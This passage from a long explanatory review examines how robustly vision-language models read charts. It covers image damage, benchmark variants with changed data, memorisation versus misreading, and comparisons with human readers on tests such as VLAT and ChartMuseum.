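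GPT-4o did badly on every design, scoring 9 on the basic one. Even when the axis ran only to single digits, its average error was 3.4 times the size at which an answer gets no credit. On the ferry chart, that would be about 14 thousand passengers, compared with 1.5 thousand for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these errors came from assigning a value to the wrong series. Still, they show how a model can score well on ChartQA, where many charts have printed values, but be unable to estimate a bar's height with any precision.

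Chart type mattered less when the data stayed the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82 on both dot and bar charts, and 72 on line charts. In ChartR, the same model answered 99% of questions correctly on bar charts with one series but only 45% on radar charts with several. ChartR uses different data and questions for each chart, so some of that gap may come from the content rather than the chart type. Song and colleagues didn't test radar charts, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from content.

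### Damage to the image

A chart can also reach a model as a blurred photograph, a faint photocopy or a screenshot with a corner missing. Unlike redrawing, this damage can remove information. If a label becomes illegible, no reader can recover it from the image alone.

In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) took account of this by first testing how much damage people can tolerate. They applied ten kinds of damage, including blur, warping, fading, speckles and obstacles, to ChartQA charts at ten strengths each. For each kind, 42 participants started with a severe version and moved to milder ones until they could interpret the chart. The researchers then picked three levels of severity. Easy is the strongest level at which at least 90% of participants succeeded, middle is the level at which the largest number succeeded, and hard is the strongest at which anyone did. For warping, only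 four people succeeded at the hard level.

At the easy level, the best general-purpose models' scores dropped only slightly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 87.8% to 85.5%, and GPT-4o from 72.5% to 69.9%. Moured and colleagues write that even easy damage lowers scores by at least 4%, but these two results contradict that. At the hard level, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.9% and GPT-4o 45.5%. Most people also failed at that level, so these drops are not evidence that the models read charts less robustly than people do.

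Errors that compound across steps could produce a decline like Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, which is close to the fall from 89% to 53% in the earlier six-step example. But many ChartQA questions take fewer than six steps, so the reliability of each step would have to fall further than in that example.

Models trained specially for charts had more trouble. ChartInstruct, ChartLlama and ChartAssistant each lost between 28 and 32 points at the easy level, where nine in ten people could still answer. Two other specialised models, TinyChart and ChartMoE, lost only about 6, so specialisation alone can't be the cause. Moured and colleagues suggest that the weaker models' training relied too heavily on synthetic charts, which would fit the explanation based on unfamiliar designs.

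They also combined the results into a single robustness score. If *A* is a model's accuracy on clean charts and *Aₓ* its accuracy at severity level *x*, the score is the average over the three levels of

1 − (1 − *Aₓ*) / ((*Aₓ*/*A*)² + 1/*A*).

The researchers say this measure runs from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for no loss. But a model that scores 80% on both clean and damaged charts gets only 0.91, while one that drops from 60% to zero still gets 0.40. The measure mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy, so the losses in percentage points are easier to interpret.

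CHAOS also alters the question instead of the chart in five ways, such as swapping or deleting letters. At the easy level, these changes lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.9 points, more than twice its loss from damaged images. But the participants had judged only damaged charts, so the two easy levels aren't comparable in severity. Still, typing errors in the questions can make a chart-reading test underestimate a model.

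One of the ten kinds of image damage shifts and rotates the chart, sometimes so far that the answer is no longer visible. Models then often invented a plausible value, guessed by arithmetic or used facts learned in training. This problem is different from sensitivity to a chart's position, because the answer is missing and a good reader would say so.

In *Losing the Plot* (2025), Shin, Sampson and colleagues tested, among other things, whether models notice such gaps. They had ChatGPT and Gemini generate 100 multiple-choice questions about 100 complex charts, each asking which of several statements was false, and then revised the questions that were wrong or too simple. On the undamaged charts, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88% right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 76% and GPT-4o got 70%. The researchers then applied ten kinds of damage to the charts, at a minor and a major level.

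The effects varied widely between models and kinds of damage. Heavy image compression lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 1, and both drops are well within chance for 100 questions. Severe motion blur brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to 45%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 77%. Severe defocus blur cut Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50%. In ChartR, mild blur had lowered the score of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 2.5 points. A claim that a model is or isn't robust to blur therefore means little without the kind and strength of the blur.

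Models sometimes flagged a problem or asked for a clearer image when a chart was blurred. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 25 of the 100 charts with severe motion blur, and GPT-4o did so on 20 of those with severe defocus blur. The models almost never mentioned damage from noise, pixelation or compression. Asking for a clearer image is reasonable when a chart is illegible, but it doesn't count as a correct answer, so accuracy alone can make a cautious model look worse than one that guesses.

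Shin and colleagues also covered up to 7% of each chart. When they hid the most important areas, such as axis labels and legends, accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points in all three models. Covering a similar area in the corners lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. Even a perfect reader would lose some accuracy with the labels hidden, but the models often answered from what remained visible without mentioning that part of the chart was missing.

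## Experiments that keep the question and change the data

Changing a chart's data can expose a model that repeats a remembered answer, which redrawing the same data can't do. Researchers have tested models with altered images for several years. *HallusionBench* (2023), for example, asked questions about pictures that people had edited. Jiang and colleagues automated the editing with their system, Chartographer, which turns a chart into a program that can draw the same chart with different numbers.

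### How Chartographer makes new charts

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, first extracts the data from a chart and writes a Python function to redraw it. For the ferry chart, the data would be the eight passenger figures, and the function would set the colours, axis and legend. Running the function redraws the chart, and automated checks compare the result with the source image. If they find a mismatch that needs correcting, the model revises its code, for up to five rounds.

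Four members of the research team then reviewed the redrawn charts. They first judged a sample independently and discussed their disagreements, then divided up the full collection. They checked each chart's layout, scales, labels, legends and values, and whether a reader could still answer the question. They fixed recurring problems that the automatic revision couldn't, such as overlapping labels, and rejected charts that differed too much from the source. Since only one person reviewed each chart in the full collection, we don't know how often two reviewers would have disagreed.

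For each accepted chart, GPT-5.2 wrote another program that generates new data in the same format. The program had to change rankings, proportions or trends, not just shift each value slightly. Jiang and colleagues ran it with ten random seeds to get ten variants. A separate program computed the correct answer for each variant. On the ferry chart, it would look up the South route's four values and return the largest. The question normally stayed the same word for word, with small edits only where the new data would have made it unanswerable.

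The team started with 335 charts from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum and kept 321, with 440 questions. The excluded charts were mostly unusual designs that the system couldn't reproduce, such as energy-flow diagrams with many connected paths, so the results may not apply to such designs.

The test covered 15 models, nine proprietary and six open. The newest, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, date from the first half of 2026. For each question, a model saw 12 images: the original chart, the redrawn chart and the ten variants. It had to give a brief rationale before its answer. The grader accepted close approximations for values read from an axis, so 63 would normally count as correct for a bar at 62.

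### Accuracy on the new charts

Let *O* be a model's accuracy on the original charts and *V* its accuracy on all the variants. The relative change is

(*V* − *O*) / *O*.

Conditional variant accuracy, *C*, uses only the questions that the model got right on the original charts. If there are *n* such questions, and the model correctly answers *cᵢ* of the ten variants of question *i*, then

*C* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*) / 10*n*.

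On ChartMuseum, GPT-5.4 answered 100 of the 142 original questions (70.4%) correctly. Its accuracy on the variants was 55.4%, a relative drop of 21.3%. The 100 questions it got right had 1,000 variants in total, and it answered 634 of these correctly, so its conditional variant accuracy was 63.4%.

Of the 100 questions that GPT-5.4 got right at first, it missed at least one variant on 81 and answered all ten correctly on the other 19. If its chance of getting each variant right had been an independent 63.4%, it would have got all ten right on only about one question in a hundred, so it was evidently more reliable on some questions than on others. It also got about 36% of the variants right on the 42 questions it had originally missed, so a wrong answer on one chart doesn't mean that a model can never do the task.

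The size of the fall depends heavily on the benchmark. These are averages over the fifteen models:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on redrawn charts | Relative change, originals to variants | Relative change, redrawn charts to variants | Conditional variant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.2% | 88.4% | −4.3% | −4.5% | 89.8% |
| CharXiv | 49.6% | 54.0% | +1.1% | −6.1% | 62.5% |
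| ChartMuseum | 45.0% | 44.9% | −18.2% | −17.1% | 51.2% |

Changing the data lowered accuracy only slightly on ChartQA, probably because many of its charts have printed values. Tang and colleagues found that the text in the charts is enough to answer most ChartQA questions but few ChartMuseum questions. If a variant prints its new values above the bars, a model that reads text well can copy the right number without judging the bars' heights.

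On CharXiv, accuracy on the variants was no lower on average than on the originals. But the models scored more than 4 points higher on redrawn charts with the same data than on the originals. Jiang and colleagues note that many originals are low-resolution images collected from the web, whereas their code draws clean, sharp charts. The variants are just as sharp, so a gain from clearer images seems to have roughly offset a loss from new data. The loss appears only when the variants are compared with the redrawn charts.

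Averages of relative changes can also mislead, because a change of the same number of points counts for more when a model starts from a low score. A weak model that rises from 20% to 24% counts as +20%, and a strong one that falls from 80% to 76% counts as −5%. The average of the two is +7.5%, although their mean accuracy is still 50%. The models tested on CharXiv vary widely in accuracy, so an average near zero can hide falls among the strong ones.

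### What luck alone would produce

GPT-5.4's conditional variant accuracy of 63.4% doesn't show that new data made it fail on more than a third of the questions it could do, because a correct answer on the original doesn't prove that the model could do the task every time. Suppose each answer, on any chart, has an independent 70% chance of being right. The model will score 70% on the originals and 70% on the variants. Its conditional variant accuracy will also be 70%, because getting the original right doesn't affect its chance of getting the variant right. The model will miss 30% of those variants even though the new data made the task no harder.

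Real questions differ in difficulty. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a model gets question *i* right, and suppose that this chance is the same for the original and every variant. Harder questions are less likely to pass the selection, so those that pass are easier than average. Over many questions, the expected result is

*C* = mean(*pᵢ*²) / mean(*pᵢ*) = mean(*pᵢ*) + variance(*pᵢ*) / mean(*pᵢ*).

The variance can't be negative, so *C* should be at least as high as the model's accuracy on the originals. In the earlier example with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, the model scored 75% in the first run, then 80% when rerun on the questions it had got right. Conditional variant accuracy is therefore best compared with accuracy on the original charts, not with 100%.

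GPT-5.4 falls short of that yardstick on ChartMuseum, with 63.4% against 70.4%. Luck of this kind can't explain the gap, so something about the variants must have lowered its chances. GPT-4o got 34.5% of the originals right and had a conditional variant accuracy of 44.7%, which by itself would be compatible with new data having no effect. But its accuracy on all the variants was only 28.7%. Comparing accuracy on all the originals with accuracy on all the variants shows the loss because it doesn't select questions by their first result.

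The selection effect can be large, as an example from outside chart reading shows. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalyses a benchmark in which AI agents attempt tasks with and without packaged instructions called skills. Among combinations where the agents had done very well without skills, adding them appeared to lower success by 20.8 points. On separate trials that weren't used to choose those combinations, the difference was only 0.1 points, because many of the high starting scores had been due to luck.

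To test whether the drop was due to chance, Jiang and colleagues ran five OpenAI models on ChartMuseum two more times. Over the three runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 69.0% on the originals and 55.8% on the variants, and its conditional variant accuracy averaged 66.7%. All five models did worse on the variants than on the originals in every run, so the drop was not an accident of one set of answers.

They also counted how many individual failures recurred across runs. A failure is a case where a model got the original right and at least one of the ten variants wrong. The first run had 321 failures, and 216 of them (67%) recurred in both other runs. The recurrence rate was 77% for GPT-5.4 (62 of 81) and 53% for GPT-4o (25 of 47).

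This measure is looser than it sounds because it counts a failure as recurring even if a different variant fails each time. A model that always solved the original and had an independent 10% chance of missing each variant would miss at least one of the ten in 65% of runs, so about 42% of its first-run failures would "recur" in both later runs by chance. But the measure also requires the model to solve the original in all three runs, which excludes some cases. The recurrence rate shows that certain questions keep causing trouble, but not that particular variants do.

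The average relative drop on ChartMuseum was also similar across the three language models that graded the answers, ranging from 18.2% to 19.5%.

### Redrawn charts as a control

Each variant differs from the original chart because it has new data and because a program drew it. The redrawn chart also comes from a program but keeps the original data, so it serves as a control.

Research on text shows why such a control matters. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so most of what looked like gender bias was a general sensitivity to edits.

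The same test on charts has a less extreme result. This comparison pools the answers of all fifteen models to the original and redrawn charts:

| Benchmark | Right on original, wrong on redrawn chart | Wrong on original, right on redrawn chart | Correct originals missed on redrawn chart | Average share missed on variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91 | 95 | 5% of 1,985 | 10% |
| CharXiv | 192 | 289 | 17% of 1,102 | 38% |
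| ChartMuseum | 215 | 213 | 22% of 959 | 49% |

When ChartMuseum charts were redrawn with the same data, the models missed 22% of the questions they had just answered correctly. In all three benchmarks, redrawing alone caused a little under half as many failures as new data did. The comparison is approximate because the last column weights all models equally, while the column before it gives more weight to models that answered more of the original questions correctly. But even the best model on ChartMuseum, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 35% of the variants of questions it had solved, well above the 22% for redrawing alone.

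On ChartMuseum, 215 correct answers became wrong on the redrawn charts, but 213 wrong answers also became right, so average accuracy hardly changed. For example, one question asked at which value on the horizontal axis two curves came closest. GPT-5.4 mini answered about 440 megawatts on the original chart, but gave the correct answer of 200 on the redrawn chart. Another question asked for the activity in which one model outperformed another by the largest margin. GPT-5.4 mini named two wrong activities on the original chart, but gave the right one, "front pocket", on the redrawn chart.

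Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found a similar pattern in language models that received thousands of nonsense words before each question. On one multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.6 points, after a correction for chance. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, accuracy fell by 26.2 points. The affected questions differed between models.

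To correct for chance, the researchers asked each question 20 times without the extra words and estimated how much the results would vary anyway. Chartographer's comparison of original and redrawn charts has no equivalent step. Some of its 215 losses and 213 gains must come from models answering differently when asked twice about the same image, and others from real sensitivity to fonts, line thickness or resolution, but the counts alone can't establish how many come from each.

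The quality of the redrawing is unlikely to be the main cause. Reviewers audited all 98 ChartMuseum charts and found minor differences of style in every chart but no major faults. They judged 138 of the 142 questions to be about as hard as before, two easier and two harder. The reviewers belonged to the research team, which is a weakness, but the models' average scores were equal on the original and redrawn charts, which supports their judgement. Jiang and colleagues also tested copies of the redrawn charts shrunk to 75% and 50% of their width and height, to study resolution separately. Resolution can't explain the fall in scores from redrawn charts to variants, because the same code draws both.

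On ChartMuseum, average accuracy was 44.9% on the redrawn charts and 36.2% on the variants. This gap of about 9 points is the best single estimate of how much changing the data lowers accuracy, because it involves no selection and both sets of charts come from the same code. It is much smaller than the 49-point shortfall in conditional variant accuracy, but it is still a loss of almost one in five correct answers.

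The control doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that recognises a redrawn chart can still give the answer it remembers. Contamination could therefore have raised scores on the redrawn charts as much as on the originals, in which case accuracy on the variants would be closer to the models' real ability. The same pattern of scores would also appear without contamination if the variants were harder to read. The audit found the redrawn charts and the originals equally difficult, but that finding doesn't cover the variants.

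### Text questions and visual questions

Tang and colleagues had sorted the questions in ChartMuseum into four types. Text questions depend almost entirely on words and numbers written on the chart. Visual questions are easiest to answer from shapes, positions and colours. Some questions allow either approach, and others, which they call synthesis questions, require both. Jiang and colleagues report these conditional variant accuracies:

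| Type of question | Proprietary models | Open models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.7% | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Either text or visual | 62.0% | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| Synthesis of both | 53.2% | 41.3% | 58.3% |
| Visual | 46.0% | 33.1% | 51.1% |

The proprietary models were much better at repeating their success on charts with changed data when they could read the answer from text. This is consistent with the drop in performance when printed values were removed, and with the small drops on ChartQA.

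But the selection effect applies here too. Tang and colleagues found that every model they tested was 35–55% less accurate on visual questions than on text questions. When models often get a type of question wrong, a larger share of their correct answers will be lucky, so conditional variant accuracy would be lower for that type even if changing the data made the questions no harder. The table is good evidence that these models are unreliable on visual questions, but weaker evidence that changing the data reduces their accuracy more on visual questions than on text questions.

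The number of questions is also small. Text questions make up about 12% of ChartMuseum's main test set. Chartographer uses the smaller development set, which has only about 17 text questions if the mix is similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.2% on text variants would then be based on only a few charts, each with ten versions.

Individual cases show that the type of question matters. One chart prints each political party's number of seats, and the question requires a simple calculation from those numbers. When the new data changed the answer from 47 to 72, the proprietary models whose answers Jiang and colleagues display all got it right. The chart described earlier, in which a line peaks at an unlabelled month, was harder. The line now peaked in December 2024, but the axis labelled only November, not December. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered November, while GPT-5.4 worked out the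 missing month.

One question about a CharXiv chart asks how many steps separate two points on a staircase-shaped line. On the original chart the answer was 4, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini counted correctly. On a variant where the answer was 6, they answered 10, 4 and 5. Another question asks how many bars in one panel exceed 0.25. With the original data the answer was 2, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o got it right. With new data the answer was 3, and they answered 4, 5 and 1.

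Several bars in that panel were close to the cutoff, so a slight misreading of height could change the count. Counting six steps also leaves more room for error than counting four. These variants may demand more precision than their originals did, since a program can compute a correct answer that is hard to read from the chart.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some variants require reasoning that the original didn't. They describe this as a strength, because a good reader should cope with whatever the new chart requires. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model handles new charts of a familiar kind. But it makes it harder to tell whether the model's first answer came from reading the chart, because a model could read the original properly and still fail a variant that requires more reasoning.

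### Stale predictions and noisy updates

When a model got the original right and a variant wrong, it more often gave a new wrong answer than the old one. These are the average outcomes on the variants of questions that models had solved:

| Benchmark and models | Correct | Noisy update | Stale prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| ChartQA, open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
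| CharXiv, proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| CharXiv, open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| ChartMuseum, proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
| ChartMuseum, open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

On ChartMuseum, stale predictions make up only about 22% of the proprietary models' errors and 27% of the open models'. They would have been the more common error if the models had mainly repeated memorised answers. GPT-5.4 made 275 noisy updates and 91 stale predictions there. The open models varied more. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave a stale answer on 27% of the ChartMuseum variants, and InternVL3-8B did so on 23% of those from CharXiv. Models can repeat their old answers far more often on other kinds of image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a small Qwen model repeated its original count for 131 of 138 edited pictures.

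Even the 22–27% doesn't have to come from memory. Tang and colleagues wrote each ChartMuseum question to have at least four possible answers. A model that picked among the wrong answers at random would repeat its old answer a third of the time if there were four possible answers, and a ninth of the time if there were ten. The observed share falls between these figures, so random errors alone could explain it on a mixture of such questions.

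Jiang and colleagues' counting rules also affect the shares. They include variants where the correct answer stays the same, because the visual evidence has still changed. On these variants, a model that repeated a memorised answer would get credit for a correct update, and any error has to be a noisy update. On one CharXiv chart, the correct line was labelled 0.13 both before and after the change, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all switched to the line labelled 0.30. An error is labelled stale only if the final answer exactly matches the old one after some tidying of the text, so if a model repeats its old answer in different words, the error counts as noisy. Both rules would make memorisation look rarer than it is.

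One case looks more like recall than the rest. A ChartMuseum chart shows the activities of a person's life as coloured bands along an age axis, with red bands for "Time Wasters". The question asks which time waster lasted longest. On the original chart, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all correctly answered watching TV. On a variant with different band lengths, another activity lasted longest, but all three models still answered watching TV. GPT-5.4 also repeated its explanation almost word for word, saying that watching TV started in early childhood, continued into adulthood and outlasted video games and concerts.

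Memory of the original chart could explain these answers, and so could general knowledge, since people do watch TV for most of their lives. The models could also have misjudged the picture, because the bands have irregular shapes with no marks at their ends and the variant looks much like the original.

The models' explanations give some support to the third possibility. On the original chart, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the start of TV watching at age 1 or 2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro put it at about 6, so at least one of them misread the band by several years. On the variant, the starting age changed to about 3 or 4 for Claude and about 4 for Gemini. Both seem to have read the new chart but reached the old conclusion. However, a model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it got the answer, so the ages are only weak evidence.

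To see whether such repetition was typical, Jiang and colleagues took all the stale predictions by these three models on ChartMuseum and an equal number of their noisy updates, 504 cases in all. A language model that didn't see the final answers rated, from 0 to 100, how much each explanation reused claims about the chart from the tested model's explanation of the original. For GPT-5.4, the average was 89 for stale predictions and 59 for noisy updates. Stale predictions also averaged higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 29 points, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 20.

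Some of that difference comes from the way the groups are defined. Two explanations that both conclude that watching TV lasted longest must share at least that claim, which two explanations with different answers can't. A fairer comparison would use variants where the model was right both times and the answer stayed the same, since those explanations would be correct to share a conclusion. Jiang and colleagues say that the similarity is consistent with memorisation but doesn't distinguish it from chance, harder variants or misreading.

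Noisy updates, such as answering November for December or 5 steps for 6, are also ambiguous. They look like near misses, but either imprecise reading or a shortcut can cause them. A shortcut should produce predictable wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for these in LegendBench by testing whether a model ranks the lines or bars in a plot by their order in the legend. For each chart, they rotated the legend so that every name appeared once in every position, without changing the data or the correct ranks.

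Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, got 58% of the ranks right when the legend order matched them and 30% when it didn't. In the mismatched cases, 36% of its answers were the name's position in the legend, so it gave that position more often than the correct rank. If its errors on a five-series chart had been spread evenly over the four wrong ranks, only about 18% of answers would have matched the legend position. For 16% of the names, the model's answer followed the legend through every rotation.

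LegendBench also includes edits that reassign colours to different names, which changes the answer but not the plotted data. GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, answered 31.0% of questions about these charts correctly, compared with 61.2% after harmless edits such as moving the legend. The more recent GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.2% on the reassigned charts and 76.9% after harmless edits, so it did no worse when the answer had to change.

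## Comparisons with human readers

A model that loses accuracy on a changed chart is brittle only if a competent person would have coped with the change. Otherwise, the chart has simply become harder to read. Suppose that after a change, a model's accuracy goes from *M*₀ to *M*₁, and people's accuracy goes from *H*₀ to *H*₁. The part of the fall that is specific to the model is

(*M*₀ − *M*₁) − (*H*₀ − *H*₁).

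To compare a model with people, subtracting the human drop in accuracy from the model's drop gives how much more the model is affected by a change to a chart. If the model falls from 90% to 70% and people fall from 95% to 75%, the difference is zero. If people fall only to 93%, it is 18 percentage points. This calculation needs human scores on both versions of a chart, which few researchers have collected. Most comparisons with people use a single version, so they measure how well a model reads charts but not how much its accuracy drops when a chart changes.

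### A literacy test with new data

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which Lee, Kim and Kwon published in 2017, measures how well members of the public read charts. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 types of chart, including line charts, pie charts and shaded maps. The questions cover eight tasks, such as retrieving a value, finding the highest value or identifying a trend. The published results give the share of people who answered each question correctly.

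Because the test is public, a model may have learned the answers in training. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, therefore redrew all 12 charts with new data that changed every correct answer. They also left out printed values. Starting in January 2024, they asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each question 120 times, varying the order of the options.

GPT-4 and Gemini each got about 38% right on average over the 53 questions, compared with 65% for people and 33% for random guessing. GPT-4 did better than people on 14 questions and Gemini on 15, but even these counts overstate the models' ability. People taking the original test could skip a question, whereas Hong and colleagues removed that option and told the models to guess. On five of the 16 true-or-false questions, fewer than half of the people had answered correctly, so random guessing would do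 better than people on average.

The researchers also put the questions to text-only versions of the two models, without the charts. On 40 questions about named products, places and organisations, GPT-4 got about a third right both with and without the chart, while Gemini got 39% right with it and 33% without. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on prior knowledge. But a model that couldn't read the chart and guessed would also score about the same in both conditions, so the averages alone don't establish this.

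Scores far below chance are stronger evidence. One true-or-false statement was that Lenovo had a larger share of the smartphone market than Samsung. Everyone in the human study had judged it correctly from the original pie chart. The new data reversed the correct answer, and GPT-4 was wrong on all 120 attempts with the chart and all 120 without it, as a model would be if it answered from knowledge of the real market.

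When the researchers replaced the company names with neutral labels, GPT-4's accuracy on this question rose from zero to 43%. That is no better than guessing, so hiding the names stopped GPT-4 from using its prior knowledge but didn't get it to read the chart. Gemini's accuracy rose from 43% to 99%, but it also scored 98% with neutral labels and no chart, so it must have favoured one of the two answers regardless of the data. Across all 40 questions, hiding the names raised GPT-4's average from 31% to 42% and Gemini's from 39% to 43%.

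Another experiment removed the answer options. The new map put Indiana's unemployment rate in 2015 between 1.1% and 2.3%. In 480 attempts, half of them with the map, the models answered correctly only once, and their answers tended to be close to the real rate. They did much better on a histogram of invented taxi ratings, where they had no real figure to recall. With the chart, GPT-4 correctly identified the most common rating in all 120 attempts and Gemini did so in 119. The two models were right only twice without the chart.

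The contrast between these questions suggests that prior knowledge interfered, but the map was also harder to read. Only 24% of people had answered the original version of the Indiana question correctly. The question format mattered too. When the taxi question included answer options, GPT-4 answered correctly only 6% of the time and Gemini 13%, even though both could evidently find the tallest bar.

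### The 2026 repeat

In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (June 2026), Seto, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. Some of them had been on the earlier team. They used the same instructions but made another new set of charts, questions and answers. Each model again answered every question 120 times.

| Reader | Version of the test | Average accuracy | Questions answered better than people, out of 53 |
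|---|---|---|---|
| People | Original | 65% | – |
| Random guessing | Any | 33% | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 38% | 14 |
| Gemini | 2025 | 38% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | 79.9% | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2026 | 91.1% | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 93.7% | 47 |

The last column counts the questions on which the reader scored more than 5 points above people. For the 2026 models, it also includes questions with perfect scores. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 41 questions correctly on every attempt.

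The newer models did best relative to people on some of the tasks that people find hardest. Only 15% of people could read the value of one layer in a stacked area chart, which requires estimating the values at its top and bottom edges and subtracting. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash got this right every time. On the equivalent question about a stacked bar chart, people scored 38%, GPT-5.2 Pro 95% and Gemini 3 Flash 100%.

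The models also did poorly on a few tasks that people find easy. In a stacked area chart, 97% of people found the peak of one layer, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro were wrong every time and Gemini 3 Flash was right on only 35% of attempts. People scored 85% at reading a value from a scatter plot, while the best of the three models scored 33%. GPT-5.2 Pro compared two states on a map correctly on only 1% of attempts, while 92% of people did so and Gemini 3 Flash was right every time.

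These errors recurred over 120 attempts, so they weren't due to chance. But the test has only one chart of each type, so it can't show whether the models struggle with scatter plots in general or just with the one tested. When all three models fail the same question, the cause may also be an ambiguous chart or a wrong reference answer.

The strangest result came when Seto and colleagues added one example to each question, consisting of a chart, a question and its answer from an earlier version of the test. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 57.3%, while GPT-5.2 Pro's rose to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 95.2%. When the example also included the steps of the solution, Claude scored 56.8%.

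Seto and colleagues think their scoring was at fault. The instructions asked for only the letter of the correct option, but Claude tended to explain its answer and discuss every option, so the grading script could mark a response wrong even when its conclusion was right.

The scores for individual questions fit this explanation. When Claude was given an example, its recorded accuracy at reading a value from a line chart fell from 100% to zero, and the same happened with a pie chart. Yet it scored 94% or more on 13 of the 16 true-or-false questions. An example is unlikely to stop a model from reading a line chart without also harming its judgement of true-or-false statements. But a simple script has more chances to pick the wrong letter from a response that discusses four lettered options than from one that discusses two.

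The same problem may have lowered Claude's original score of 79.9%. Without an example, Claude scored 5% at finding the range of values in a bar chart, which the other two models always got right. Seto and colleagues kept the old instructions so they could compare their results with those from 2025. They don't report regrading Claude's answers by hand, so its true score remains uncertain.

The comparison with people is also approximate. People in the original study saw only the original charts and had only 25 seconds for each question. The new data in the rebuilt charts may have made some questions easier or harder. A model's lead of a few points on any one question therefore means little.

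Between the two rebuilt versions, the best scores rose from barely above guessing to more than 90%. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain an improvement that large, and the models are unlikely to have seen the charts in training. GPT-4's poor results on simple charts are therefore weak evidence about models released two years later. But each model was tested on only one version of each chart, so these averages don't measure how often it would fail if the chart were changed. GPT-5.4, for example, still lost about 13 points when Chartographer changed the data in the more difficult charts of ChartMuseum.

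### Harder charts and more of them

The gap between people and models was much wider on ChartMuseum in 2025. Tang and colleagues report that people answered 93% of the questions correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 63.0%. The best open models reached 38.5%. GPT-5.4 has since reached 70.4% on a subset of the questions.

The people in this comparison were not members of the public. They were six of the computer scientists who had written the benchmark's questions, although none of them answered their own. They worked in two groups of three, and each group answered 50 questions. The score of 93% is for the majority answer in each group, which can be more accurate than any one member. If three readers each have an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least two of them are right is

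3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each expert is right 84% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A single expert's accuracy could therefore be several points below the published figure, but even 84% is well above the score of any model Tang and colleagues tested.

People and models also found different questions difficult. People correctly answered 56 of the 57 visual questions (98%) and 37 of the other 43 (86%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the visual questions, with 53% correct compared with about 73% on the rest. The samples are small, but they suggest that many of these questions were hard because of how the models read charts, not because the charts were illegible.

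Tang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving out questions that depended only on text. Many errors came from choosing the wrong object, for example by confusing two legend colours, or from misjudging which of two objects was larger. In 16% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to work out exact numbers when the question required a comparison by eye, and it sometimes gave up when it couldn't find them.

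The people Gillan and colleagues timed compared positions by eye as well as looking up values. A model that always looks up values has to make several estimates where a person makes one comparison, and any of those estimates can be wrong. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason for longer raised its score only from 60.3% to 61.7%.

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of visual complexity with charts that had no text to copy. They wrote 13 questions about five types of chart, including histograms, scatter plots and line charts. One question asked which of several histograms had a long tail to the left. One version showed the histograms side by side in separate panels, and another overlapped them in a single panel. The researchers then raised the number of figures from three to nine.

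As the number of histograms grew, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy declined steadily in both layouts, while people's accuracy did not change significantly. Because people answered the same kinds of questions at each level, this comparison comes closer to testing brittleness than the overall ChartMuseum scores do.

Errors that multiply could produce this result. To list every histogram with a left tail, a reader has to judge all of them correctly:

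| Chance of judging each histogram correctly | Three histograms | Nine histograms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 63% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 96% |

If errors are independent, as this illustration assumes, a small difference in reliability becomes a large gap as the chart gets busier. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The study also tested only one model, from early 2025, and the human readers were again members of the research team.

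### Charts that mislead people too

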